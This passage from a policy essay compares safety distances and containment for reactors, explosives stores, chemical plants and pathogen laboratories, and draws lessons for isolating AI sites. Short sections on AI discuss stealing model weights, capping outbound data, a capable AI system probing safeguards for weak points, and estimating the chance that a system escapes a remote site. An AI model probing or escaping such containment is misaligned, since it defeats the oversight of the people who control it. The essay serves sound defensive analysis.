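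Much of the radioactive material blew out to sea. Some of the rest fell with rain and snow in a strip to the north-west, and in April the government ordered the evacuation of Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres (25 miles) from the plant, which had taken in people from closer places. Many areas closer to the plant in other directions received much less. No single radius would have fitted this pattern, because a 10-mile circle was too small and evacuating a 25-mile circle would have moved many people for little benefit.

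The two larger reactors that melted down at Fukushima each produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat, for which the 1950 formula gives a radius of 15.5 miles, or 25 kilometres. A circle of that radius would have covered the entire 20-kilometre zone but not Iitate. The closeness of the two figures is partly luck, since the formula covered only one reactor and did not account for wind. Still, the formula came closer to matching the area Japan had to clear than the exclusion boundaries of modern plants do, since those usually lie within about a mile of the reactor.

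Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardship that followed, many of them among the old and sick. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no documented harm to residents' health from the radiation itself. Some of those who died would probably have been safer staying indoors. The dose calculation counts the radiation that people avoid by evacuating but not the harm of moving them, so it overstates how well an evacuation plan can substitute for empty land.

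### Britain's version of the trade

Britain also came to allow reactors closer to people, but it relied on a different piece of equipment. Its early gas-cooled power stations had no American-style containment buildings, so the government put most of them on thinly populated stretches of coast. Officials counted the people in each direction as well as at each distance, to limit how many a radioactive plume could reach whichever way the wind blew. A fire in a military reactor at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, had already shown the limits of remote siting in 1957. Few people lived nearby, but the authorities had to stop sales of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

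In 1968 the government accepted "semi-urban" sites for a newer reactor design, and the first stations under that policy were built at Hartlepool and Heysham, close to sizeable towns. The design enclosed the reactor and its boilers in a thick concrete vessel held in compression by steel cables. Engineers expected such a vessel to crack and leak gradually instead of bursting. Ministers relaxed the siting policy because of this prediction, which other engineers could examine. Like the Americans, the ministers still did not accept city-centre sites.

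### Smaller reactors and the rules of 2026

Many companies now want to build reactors with a small fraction of the power of Zion's reactors. A smaller core holds less radioactive material, and some designs cool themselves without pumps, so a fixed 10-mile zone may be far too large for them. In 2023 the NRC let developers of small and other new reactors calculate the zone instead. The zone covers the land where someone could receive more than 1 rem in the four days after a release, and the calculation accounts for how likely each accident is. If the calculated dose at the fence is below that level, the zone can end there.

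Part 53, a new set of optional licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 keeps the 25-rem limit at the boundaries of the exclusion area and the low population zone. The rules also keep the preference for thinly populated sites but allow denser ones after an assessment of "societal risks and benefits". The NRC has not defined that phrase, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so it is unclear how much benefit would justify a more populated site.

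In July 2026 the NRC proposed bringing the same flexibility into Part 100. The change was part of a 553-page overhaul that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called potentially the agency's most consequential in a generation. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. An executive order of May 2025 had told the agency to rewrite its rules and concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The siting changes were still a proposal on 22 October, when the agency finalised a different rule on the use of test data from government reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major reactor rule to come out of the order.

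The newer rules depend more heavily on probabilities. The 1962 calculation started from an assumed meltdown and gave the distance people had to be from the reactor. Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central to emergency planning, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. Analysts using this method trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. This is a better guide to risk if the estimates are good, but if they are a hundred times too low, a plant may have an emergency zone that ends at its fence when it needs one of several miles.

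### Did engineering earn it?

One reading of this history is that better engineering justified the shorter distances. Three Mile Island supports this reading because the containment building worked as its designers had said it would, in a real meltdown. So does Ravenswood, where the regulator's staff checked the substitute for distance and found it inadequate. At Zion, the staff demanded charcoal filters that the company had not planned. The case for smaller zones around smaller reactors also has a physical basis, since a smaller core contains less radioactive material to release.

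The other reading is that the distances shrank because they cost companies money. *The Commercial Demand is Born* points out that companies had to buy the exclusion area, so they pressed manufacturers for safeguards that would make it smaller. For Consolidated Edison, the cost of distance was $3 million a mile. The AEC had a legal duty to promote the industry it regulated, and its commissioners overruled the staff who wanted a ban on city sites.

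The distances seem to have shrunk because of cost, with engineering determining by how much. The order of events supports this, since the AEC often issued permits before there was evidence that the engineered safeguards worked. In November 1964, the safeguards committee reported that emergency core sprays and water injection "might not function" in an accident and that some safeguards still needed testing. By the end of that year, the AEC had nevertheless approved three sizeable plants close to metropolitan areas, relying on a mix of distance and equipment. The concern that a meltdown could break the containment became prominent only afterwards.

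### Whether AI has anything to calculate or test

Outsiders could at least check the trade. A physicist can use a reactor's power and running time to calculate how much iodine its core holds, and can estimate the dose downwind. An engineer can pressurise a containment building and measure how much it leaks. The AEC's staff didn't have to take Forbes's word about Times Square, because they could model his company's design and calculate the dose.

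Theft of the weights over a network is the AI danger most like this. A cap on outgoing data works much like a leak rate, because an inspector can measure the maximum rate by sending test traffic through the link. An operator who wanted to relax some other protection in return for a tighter cap could support the request with a calculation.

No such calculation exists for a model's escape or harmful advice, because nobody knows how much harm a kilobyte of output does. The model's capabilities would be the equivalent of the iodine in a reactor's core. Developers try to measure them with tests, but a test shows only what the model did on that occasion, and someone with better tools or questions may get more out of the model.

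AI safeguards are also harder to test than reactor buildings, because a successful test is weaker evidence of how they will perform later. A building that passes a pressure test will probably behave the same way at the same pressure in an accident, since steam presses on every weld alike. A hacker or a capable AI system would look for the weak point and could try something the testers had not thought of.

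For cases where the calculations were in doubt, the safeguards committee's 1965 draft advice on city reactors was to accept only proven types, with no large increase in power over reactors already in service. Frontier AI can rarely meet that standard, because each new model is meant to be more capable than those already in use. A developer could follow the spirit of the advice by keeping a new model isolated until it had a long operating record and then gradually opening connections. The AEC's staff thought ten years would be about right for reactor safeguards. An AI developer that waited even one year would probably be selling an outdated model, so it has a stronger reason than the power companies had to relax the isolation before it has enough evidence.

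## How explosives stores and chemical plants are kept apart from people

Explosives makers had decades of accidents to learn from, unlike the committee that set the first reactor distances, which had almost none. The makers' records led to a simple rule that the weight of explosive in a building determines how far away the nearest house must be.

### The cube-root rule

The current US military version appears in the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025):

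D = K × ∛W

The minimum distance is given by D = K × ∛W, where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K is a constant that depends on how much damage the rule-makers will accept. For houses and other inhabited buildings, K is 40 for stores of 30,000 to 100,000 pounds and rises gradually to 50 for stores above 250,000 pounds. The cube root of 300,000 is about 66.9, so a store of 300,000 pounds must be at least 3,347 feet, or just over a kilometre, from the nearest house.

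The cube root comes from geometry. A charge with twice the width, length and height weighs eight times as much. Its blast wave is also stretched by a factor of two, so any given pressure occurs twice as far away. Eight times the explosive therefore needs only twice the distance, as long as K stays the same. The military raises K for large stores because a bigger blast pushes on a wall for longer and can do more damage at the same pressure. With the military's values of K, 37,500 pounds needs 1,339 feet, and eight times that weight needs two and a half times the distance.

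An explosion would still cause some damage to a house at the required distance. The board expects repairs to cost about 5 per cent of what it would cost to replace the house, and it expects the people inside to have good protection from death or serious injury. Near the largest stores, a window one foot by two that faces the blast has a 60 per cent chance of breaking, and bigger windows are almost certain to break. Keeping nearly all the glass intact around a 300,000-pound store would take more than four miles of empty land. The choice of K is therefore a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

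An operator can also shorten the required distance by dividing the stock. If the 300,000 pounds are split equally among eight buildings, and barriers or gaps prevent one from setting off another, the required distance falls from 3,347 feet to 1,339, the distance for a single building. But stacks of that size count as one if they explode within about 0.13 seconds of each other, because their blast waves merge.

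### From accident records to a safety board

By 1719, Britain was regulating where explosives could be stored. *The American Table of Distances* (Hopler, 2007) describes an explosion in 1864 that caused damage and deaths as far as ten miles away and led to the Explosives Act of 1875.

In 1909, American explosives manufacturers began to consider how far stores should be from people. Most explosives then travelled by rail, and many stores stood close to the tracks, where they endangered passenger trains and nearby houses. A committee decided that foreign rules did not suit American conditions. It collected records of explosions over almost fifty years, the largest involving about a million pounds of explosives, according to the Institute of Makers of Explosives' *The American Table of Distances* (2026). *The History of Intraline Distance in the United States* (Hamilton and Crull, 2010) gives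 the number of accidents as more than 200. The committee looked for the distance at which buildings suffered substantial structural damage, ignoring broken windows and fallen plaster, and published its table of distances in December 1910.

The industry also used accident records to set distances inside its own factories. In 1923 Ralph Assheton compiled a report for the Institute on more than 100 explosions at manufacturing plants. It became the basis of the Institute's first table of distances within a plant, published in 1926, according to *A Modern Look at the Origins of Intra-plant Distance Tables* (Santis, 2010).

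The table did not prevent overstocking. After the First World War, ammunition meant for France piled up on the east coast, and some of it went to a Navy depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey. On 10 July 1926, lightning started a fire in a temporary storehouse there. According to Winston (2021), *The 1926 Lake Denmark Explosion*, investigators attributed the first explosion to 1,600,000 pounds of TNT in one building, although the table stopped at 500,000 pounds. The blasts destroyed every building within 2,700 feet and damaged others up to 8,700 feet away. Winston counts 19 dead, mostly Marines fighting the fires, while Zehrt (2026), *Development and Technical Bases of US Department of Defense Intermagazine Distances*, gives 21.

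New Jersey already had a law, passed in 1925, that limited each storehouse to 250,000 pounds of explosives and incorporated the American Table. In 1928 Congress made that law the standard for Army and Navy depots and created a permanent board to keep stocks dispersed and watch for dangers to people inside and outside the depots. MSIAC's *Lake Denmark* (2023) adds that the board had to survey stores close to "populous communities and industrial areas". The board was the forerunner of the one that issues today's regulation.

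In 1945 and 1946 the board paid for full-scale tests in Idaho. Engineers set off 250,000 and then 500,000 pounds of munitions inside earth-covered concrete storehouses, with others of the same design nearby. A storehouse 185 feet to the side cracked, but the munitions inside it did not move. The board then doubled the limit for that design to 500,000 pounds and cut the required gap between side-by-side storehouses from 400 feet to 185.

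The shorter gaps applied only between stores. The military decided that homes needed more distance. *Status of the U.S. DoD Munitions Safety Program*, by board staff Robertson, Finnegan and Bigej, says that a study of 66 more accidents found the American Table inadequate for powerful military explosives. The industry's table still lists 2,275 feet for 300,000 pounds of commercial explosives, about two-thirds of the military distance. The Institute advises against keeping large stores in built-up areas even at the listed distances, because a blast that reaches many buildings is more likely to hurt someone.

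### Five disasters

Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, was the main explosive in four of the five accidents below. At Bhopal the danger was a poisonous gas. A cube-root rule does not work for such a gas because the wind determines who breathes it.

| Accident | Quantity | Nearest homes | What the rules required | Deaths | How people and hazard came to be close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
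| Bhopal, India, 1984 | About 42 tonnes of methyl isocyanate in the tank that leaked | Across the road | A 1975 city plan assigned such plants to a separate zone | 3,787 in an early official count; some estimates exceed 15,000 | Settlements spread to the fence, and the plant began making a deadlier chemical |
| Toulouse, France, 2001 | 300 to 400 tonnes of substandard ammonium nitrate | A few hundred metres | Planning zones based on gas leaks, not on this warehouse exploding | 31 | The city grew around a factory dating from 1924 |
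| West, Texas, 2013 | About 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded; the site held more | About 140 metres | No distance | 15 | The town grew towards a fertiliser store |
| Tianjin, China, 2015 | 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate among 11,384 tonnes of dangerous goods | About 560 metres | 1,000 metres, and no storage of ammonium nitrate in the port | 165, with 8 missing | A company converted an ordinary container yard near a housing development |
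| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate | Less than a kilometre | No distance that anyone enforced | More than 200 | Officials unloaded a ship's cargo in 2014 and left it in a port warehouse |

West is the clearest example of encroachment, the growth of housing and business towards a hazardous site after it was built. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), has a section on how the city "came to" the company and another on the lack of zoning. The Board measured 454 feet from the explosion to an apartment complex, 552 feet to an intermediate school, 629 feet to a nursing home and 1,157 feet to a high school. The US military would require at least 1,250 feet around a store of just 500 pounds of high explosive, mainly because of flying fragments. The store at West blew up at about 7.51 in the evening, when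 the schools were closed, and the toll could have been far worse during the day.

The board found that 83 per cent of the 40 Texas sites storing this kind of fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile of a home (Texas Tribune, 2016). It can investigate accidents and recommend changes, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.

At Bhopal, the plant became more dangerous as more people settled beside it. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary opened the pesticide plant at the edge of the city in 1969 and began making methyl isocyanate there around 1980. The 1975 city plan would have put such a plant elsewhere, but the company stayed. Poor families built homes along the fence, and in 1984 the state government gave many of them legal title to the land. This protected them from eviction but also made the settlement permanent.

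### When a company breaks the rule

In Tianjin, the developer bought the land for the homes before the hazard arrived. Ordinary warehouses stood nearby at the time of the purchase in April 2010, and the developer said nobody told it when Ruihai, a logistics company, began using one of the yards for dangerous goods in 2013 (Zhengzhou Evening News, 2015). The newspaper measured 560 metres between the yard and the nearest homes. A 2001 standard required 1,000 metres from public buildings, transport routes and factories, but for residential districts the newspaper quotes only an instruction to stay far away. *How China's confused safety laws contributed to Tianjin disaster* (He) argues that such poorly defined rules put residents in danger.

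The 1,000 metres would probably not have been enough. Investigators estimated that the explosions released as much energy as 450 tonnes of TNT, for which the American military formula gives a distance of about 1,500 metres. The Chinese State Council's inquiry report, *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016), recorded severe structural damage as far as 3.6 kilometres away.

Ruihai's more serious breaches concerned what it stored. It kept ammonium nitrate in the yard, although port rules required the chemical to go straight between ship and vehicle. It also held 42.5 times as much sodium cyanide and 53.7 times as much potassium nitrate as the yard's design allowed. The company handled dangerous goods for 11 months without a permit or official approval, and one of its owners won favours from port officials with money, shopping cards and rounds of golf. When the first firefighters asked what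 was burning, the staff did not know.

Of the 165 people confirmed dead in the 2015 explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, 110 were firefighters or police. In the 2013 fertilizer plant explosion in West, Texas, 12 of the 15 dead were emergency responders. Putting the sites farther from homes would not have saved these responders, but an accurate list of what each site held and a plan for when to stay back might have.

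### When nobody classifies the hazard

The Toulouse factory was already listed as a major hazard before the explosion. Officials had planned for leaks of ammonia and chlorine, and they used those scenarios to set limits on nearby building. The warehouse that exploded held ammonium nitrate that had failed quality checks, which the factory's safety studies did not count as an explosion risk. Buildings could therefore comply with the limits and still be too close to the warehouse.

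Beirut doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Customs officials knew the ammonium nitrate in the port was dangerous, and from 2014 they wrote to judges several times asking for permission to export it or dispose of it in some other way, but nobody with the power to remove it did so. The surrounding neighbourhoods were there long before the cargo arrived, so land-use planning would have come too late, and moving the cargo was the only practical way to protect them.

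These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. Controlling nearby construction can prevent encroachment, but it doesn't stop an operator from secretly bringing in more material. Inspectors can catch a breach only if a limit has been set. Finding an unclassified hazard requires someone whose job is to look for what the safety case has left out.

### Planning, buying houses and holding less

The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 is named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It sorts sites by how much of each dangerous substance they hold and puts heavier duties on those that hold more. For methyl isocyanate the threshold is 150 kilograms, about 1/280 of the amount in the Bhopal tank. Governments must also maintain "appropriate safety distances" over the long term by controlling new plants, changes to existing ones and new building nearby.

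The directive lets each country decide the distance. The Netherlands sets its basic limit at the distance where a person who was always present would have a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident at the site. Other countries assume a particular accident and calculate how far away people need to be, as in the 1962 reactor rule.

Thresholds also leave gaps. The directive covers ordinary fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate only at sites holding 1,250 tonnes or more, so a store like the one at West could stand next to a school and still fall outside it. After the Toulouse explosion exposed another gap, the EU closed it by adding a 10-tonne threshold for substandard ammonium nitrate.

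Planning controls work better on new houses than on existing ones. In 2003 France passed a law to deal with houses already built near its most hazardous plants. Officials draw up a plan for each site that divides the surroundings into zones. In the most dangerous zones the authorities can force owners to sell, and in somewhat safer ones owners can demand that the authorities buy them out. Further away, owners may have to strengthen windows or walls. The state, the company and local authorities share the cost of the purchases.

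France produced nearly 400 of these plans, most of them years after the law's five-year deadline. Buying a house removes the people in it from danger, but is expensive and unpopular. The law therefore also lets officials pay for extra safety measures inside a plant when that costs less than buying the neighbouring homes.

Storing less of a dangerous substance is often better than keeping people away from it, because less can escape. A sister of the Bhopal plant, in Institute, West Virginia, went on storing methyl isocyanate for decades. In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris towards a tank of the chemical, but the tank survived. Bayer, which owned the plant by then, cut the amount stored by about 80 per cent and later stopped making the chemical, protecting the neighbours without moving them.

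Together, accident records and full-scale tests provide good evidence that distance and smaller quantities reduce the harm from an explosion. The Institute of Makers of Explosives says that explosions in storehouses have never killed or seriously injured anyone at the distances in its table. The institute is a trade association describing its own industry, and it also calls such explosions extremely rare, so the record may rest on few cases.

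Evidence that the laws save lives is much weaker. Europe has roughly 12,000 Seveso sites and a few dozen major accidents a year, but those figures don't show how many people would have died if planners had allowed more houses nearby. Major accidents are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to be very informative. The case for land-use planning rests mainly on the physics and on what happened in places without such planning.

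### Who controls the land and the stock

A safety distance lasts only as long as someone controls both the surrounding land and the amount stored. Owning the land is the surest way to control it, but even the US military often doesn't own all of it. When a safety distance extends past a base's boundary, the regulation requires the service to certify that the land outside does not need the protection and to watch for changes in its use, but watching does not give the base commander the power to stop a developer.

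Robertson and colleagues describe constant pressure to use the land kept clear around explosives stores, especially near ammunition ports, where the beachfront is attractive for recreation and housing. Local people want football pitches, and commanders want good relations with them. Safety staff have to argue against both, and their posts are often among the first to go unfilled. Officials also play down the risk because "an explosion has not occurred here in some time". Each request may look reasonable by itself, but a block of flats is hard to remove once people live there.

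Someone judging a proposal for a remote site should therefore ask who will own the land in thirty years and who can refuse a building permit. They should also ask who counts the stock, how often, and whether that person can order the operator to remove some of it.

### What an AI site would count

At an AI site, the nearest counterpart to the amount of explosive is computing power combined with the capability of the models kept there. Inspectors can count chips, and the number of chips limits how much a model can do on the site. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, 80,000 chips can run 10,000 copies at once. A limit on chips could reduce the scale of an accident or of misuse by the owner. The limit would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same equipment.

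The comparison does not hold for theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, however few chips the site contains, whereas stealing half of an explosives store yields only half the explosive. There is also no accepted value for AI of K, the factor used to calculate safe distances. Engineers found K for explosives by comparing known quantities of explosive with measured damage at known distances. Nobody has a similar record for models, and the harm from a copied file does not fall with distance.

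Eight small explosives stores are safer for the neighbours than one large one, whereas keeping full copies of a model in eight buildings gives a thief eight places to try. An operator could instead keep one-eighth of the weights in each building, so that no single theft would yield a working model. However, the buildings would then have to exchange data whenever the model ran, and those links would need protection too.

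An AI site's inventory could also have a gap like the one in the safety studies at Toulouse, which left out the rejected fertiliser. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and make experimental versions that they never release. Some of these may have most of the finished model's abilities but lack its safety training. An inventory that listed only finished models would leave them out.

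## How laboratories for dangerous pathogens are sited

Pathogen laboratories are the closest industrial comparison for AI, because a few particles of a virus can start an epidemic and one copy of a model can lead to many more. With explosives, the amount stored limits the damage. Holding smaller quantities of hazardous material worked well for chemical plants but helps much less with pathogens or AI models.

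Even a small release of foot-and-mouth virus can infect livestock. The virus almost never infects people but spreads very fast among cattle, pigs and sheep. A cow can catch it by breathing in about ten particles, and one infected pig breathes out about 400 million a day, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Kingsbury, 2008), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The usual standard for a laboratory air filter is to stop at least 99.97 per cent of particles. A filter that only just met it would let through 120,000 of the pig's particles each day, in principle enough to infect 12,000 cattle, though most would scatter harmlessly. A second filter behind the first would cut the number to 36, which is why the strictest laboratories often use two.

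### Four levels, and no distance

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility’s Design* (2026) describes the four biosafety levels into which laboratories sort their work. Levels 1 and 2 cover microbes of minimal and moderate hazard and require controlled access and some protective equipment. Level 3, for serious hazards, adds self-closing double doors and rooms that staff can make airtight. Level 4 rooms are always airtight, and people in them use sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

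Cattle are too large for a safety cabinet, so American laboratories that infect large animals use a special version of level 3 in which the walls of the room are the first barrier instead of the second. Staff stand next to the animal and can carry the virus out in their noses or lungs. They therefore shower, blow their noses and clean under their fingernails on the way out, and they usually have to keep away from livestock for the next five to seven days.

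None of the four biosafety levels sets an isolation distance. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project, run by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 working level-4 laboratories worldwide and 18 more under construction or planned. About three-quarters were in urban areas, close to the hospitals, universities and health agencies that use them. Governments have relied on engineered safeguards even more for these laboratories than for reactors.

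Foot-and-mouth disease is the main exception. In 1910 the German scientist Friedrich Loeffler, who had helped discover the virus, moved his experiments to Riems, a small island in the Baltic. In the 1950s the United States opened its laboratory on Plum Island, two kilometres off the coast of New York state. For decades, US law restricted live virus to coastal islands unless the agriculture secretary made an exception. Denmark used the island of Lindholm.

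Islands can become connected to the mainland. A causeway has joined Riems to the mainland since 1971, and American officials told the GAO that it no longer met the definition of an island. The Soviet army tested germ weapons on Vozrozhdeniya, an island in the Aral Sea, but irrigation shrank the sea, and by 2001 animals could walk between the island and the mainland.

Canada put its foot-and-mouth laboratory in the middle of Winnipeg. The virus infects cattle, and a city centre has hardly any, so the site isolates the virus better than a remote farm would. Australia has gone further than any of these countries. It has one of the world's best animal disease laboratories, near Melbourne, but allows only inactivated foot-and-mouth virus there and pays laboratories abroad to work with the live virus.

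### When the germs got out

In September 1978, staff on Plum Island found foot-and-mouth disease in healthy animals kept outside the laboratory compound for later experiments. Investigators never established exactly how the virus escaped. They suspected faulty air pressure near the incinerator, badly maintained filters, or water seeping past a building site where workers had removed a containment barrier before putting up its replacement. Animal handlers then probably carried the virus to the pens.

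The centre's investigators counted three lines of defence: the building, the rules on moving people and goods, and the water around the island. The first two had failed, but the third worked, and nobody found the virus on Long Island. The World Organisation for Animal Health, whose rulings affect which countries can export meat, still treated the United States as free of the disease.

Pirbright, in the south of England, is on the mainland. In the summer of 2007, a leaking drain there released virus into the soil. Vehicles could enter and leave the site freely, and they probably carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. There were eight outbreaks in two months, some of them about ten miles away. Investigators blamed poor maintenance, as they had on Plum Island.

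Kingsbury called Pirbright the best evidence for an island, and also cited escapes from Lindholm in 1968 and Riems in the 1970s. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases. She listed 14 known or suspected releases from laboratories and vaccine makers between 1960 and 2007, but gave the extent of the spread for only a few. She also said that location does not prevent a release and can only limit what happens afterward.

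The 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million people, is the best argument for keeping dangerous pathogens even a moderate distance from where people live. A military plant there released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. In the early 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found nearly all of them in a narrow strip reaching about four kilometres downwind. Farm animals died up to 50 kilometres away along the same line. The team estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the deaths were confined to the area the plume reached. A few kilometres of empty land around the plant would probably have saved most of the victims.

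Distance would have done much less to contain SARS, a lung disease that killed nearly 800 people in the epidemic of 2003. On three occasions after it ended, infected laboratory workers carried the virus out with them. A student in Singapore caught it in August 2003 from a contaminated sample of a different virus. In December a scientist in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill, and flew to a conference in Singapore before he knew he was ill. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing the following spring, researchers became infected, apparently by virus that colleagues had not fully killed before moving it to an ordinary room. One of them, a graduate student, took the train home to Anhui province, hundreds of kilometres away. Her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died. Nine people fell ill in that outbreak, and the authorities quarantined hundreds more.

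The scientist in Taiwan worked at level 4, and his infection shows that germs can leave level-4 laboratories through the staff. Kingsbury had said they could not, which was part of her reason for dismissing comparisons with those laboratories. An island would have contained the SARS cases only if the staff had stayed there until the incubation period of about ten days had passed, rather than taking a ferry home each evening.

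### Why the United States left its island

The Department of Homeland Security took over Plum Island in 2003 and soon wanted to replace its laboratory. GAO's *Biological Research* (2009) gives three reasons: the buildings were near the end of their life, the country needed more space for work on diseases that pass between animals and people, and few universities were within commuting distance of the island. In 2006 the department invited bids for a new laboratory and received 29. Its four criteria for judging them were nearby research, nearby workers, ease of building and running the site, and local support, but not the number of cattle in the area.

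Congress cleared the legal obstacle in 2008 by ordering the agriculture secretary to permit live virus at one successor laboratory, wherever that was. In January 2009 Homeland Security chose a site at Kansas State University in Manhattan, Kansas. The GAO's figures for the six finalists, with the cost of an outbreak added up from its three parts, look like this:

| Site | Livestock per square km, within 10 km | Safety risk | Modelled cost of an outbreak | Final rank |
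|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, Kansas | 20–50 | Moderate | $4.2 billion | 1 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 10–30 | Moderate | $4.1 billion | 2 |
| Athens, Georgia | 20–30 | Moderate | $3.3 billion | 3 |
| Flora, Mississippi | 10–20 | Moderate | $3.4 billion | Joint 4 |
| Butner, North Carolina | 0–30 | Moderate | $3.5 billion | Joint 4 |
| Plum Island, New York | 0 | Low | $2.8 billion | Joint 4 |

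The two sites where an outbreak would cost most ranked first and second, and the only site with a low safety risk tied for last. This is understandable, because veterinary schools and cattle experts tend to be near cattle, so a competition that rewards nearby expertise will tend to favour places with many host animals.

The GAO raised objections at each stage. Homeland Security had first relied on a 2002 study that assessed whether mainland work was technically feasible, but not whether it would be safe given human error. The study left out the history of releases, including the one on Plum Island. For its later analysis, the department predicted the spread of the virus with a model used for radioactive particles. Nobody had validated the model for this virus, and it did not cover distances beyond 10 kilometres. For Plum Island, the modellers used weather records from a town 58 miles away.

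The cost figures also understate Plum Island's advantage. The modellers started each outbreak on a farm in the county that would host the laboratory. For Plum Island that meant a farm on Long Island, so they assumed the virus had already crossed the water. Most of the $2.8 billion was lost exports, yet in 1978 American exports continued because the virus stayed on the island.

Homeland Security replied that modern containment had made a release extremely unlikely, that other countries already worked with the virus on the mainland, and that the GAO had not shown that better models would change the result. Its own security analysts thought the biggest threat was a disloyal employee, who would be equally dangerous anywhere. The GAO agreed that the risk was low but not that it was zero, and pointed out that a safer alternative was available. It concluded that the department had ranked other things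 above extra safety and should have openly stated and defended that judgement. That seems fair, because although a reasonable person could accept a little more risk in return for better science, the department had presented the sites as if there were hardly any difference between them.

### From 70 per cent to 0.11 per cent

Congress held back the construction money and had the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, review a new risk assessment. The department's analysts had described the risk as extremely low compared with the risk of the virus arriving from abroad. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* notes that nobody had estimated the risk from abroad, so the comparison had no basis. The reviewers also combined the analysts' own figures over the laboratory's planned life of 50 years and found a nearly 70 per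 cent chance that a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

The 70 per cent is often quoted as the Council's own estimate, but it was calculated from Homeland Security's figures, and the reviewers thought the real risk could be higher. Among other things, Homeland Security's analysts had overlooked the daily washing of the animal pens, which throws virus into the air, and the university's veterinary clinics next door, which are full of sick animals. A yearly chance of 2.4 per cent, which an official might well have called low if shown nothing else, compounds to about 70 per cent over 50 years (1 − 0.976^50 ≈ 0.70).

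Congress ordered the department to redo its assessment. The new one, in 2012, put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11 per cent over 50 years, or about 1 in 46,000 per year. The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in two years, before the laboratory was built.

Some of the fall may have been real. The architects had got further with the design, and the second set of reviewers thought their plans were sound. But the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) attributes much of the difference to overly optimistic assumptions. There were three main problems.

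1. Human error. The 2010 analysts had found mistakes by staff to be the likeliest cause of a release. In 2012, for at least one route, they assumed that the staff would make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere, with little justification. Earthquakes and tornadoes then came out as about 20 times likelier causes than everyday operations. The reviewers thought that the analysts had overestimated those natural hazards, which makes the low total even more surprising.
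2. Multiplication. The analysts estimated the chance of each step in a chain of failures and multiplied the results. If three steps are each ten times too low, the answer is 1,000 times too low, which is nearly the whole gap between the two assessments.
3. Independence. Suppose that each of two filters fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in 10,000. If one failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a technician who fits both filters badly, the figure is about one in 1,000. The analysts treated all events as unrelated. The record from Plum Island, where inspectors found poor filters, bad wiring and a missing barrier at the same time, suggests otherwise.

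Kingsbury's list of releases provides a rough check on both estimates. At a rate of 1 in 46,000 per year, 14 releases would have required more than 13,000 laboratories working throughout those 48 years. Many of the laboratories involved were old and badly equipped, but even the two releases since 1990 would have required about 5,000 modern laboratories, far more than have ever handled the virus. The higher estimate, 2.4 per cent a year, looks too high for a typical modern laboratory, because five laboratories would have been enough to produce those two releases. If 30 laboratories were working with the virus in that period (a guess, for illustration), the rate was about 0.4 per cent a year, which gives a 17 per cent chance of at least one release over 50 years. The new laboratory would hold more large animals than most, so its risk could be higher.

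Anyone who estimates the probability that an AI system will escape from a remote site should likewise have to state the staff error rates and their sources, the failures that could happen together, and the total probability over the life of the site rather than for a single year. AI developers have a much shorter record than pathogen laboratories to check such an estimate against.

### The Kansas laboratory in 2026

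In 2008 Homeland Security expected to open the laboratory in 2014 and build it for about $451 million. Construction finished in 2022 at a cost of $1.25 billion. As of July 2026 the laboratory was operating only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General, so it could not yet do the work it was built for.

Inspectors attributed the delay in fully opening the animal disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to its handover from Homeland Security to the Department of Agriculture. Before a laboratory can handle the most dangerous germs, its owner has to prove to federal regulators that the air systems, seals and other equipment work as designed. Homeland Security declared this process complete in 2023, but an outside firm that checked the records found 5 failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing ones. The Department of Agriculture accepted the building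 anyway in February 2024, judging that it could finish the job faster as the owner. It has since spent at least $75.8 million on repairs, new checks and running laboratory space it could not use. Chilson (2026), in *Manhattan’s $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says*, mentions problems with the air supply, rooms that would not seal, and missing gates for controlling the animals.

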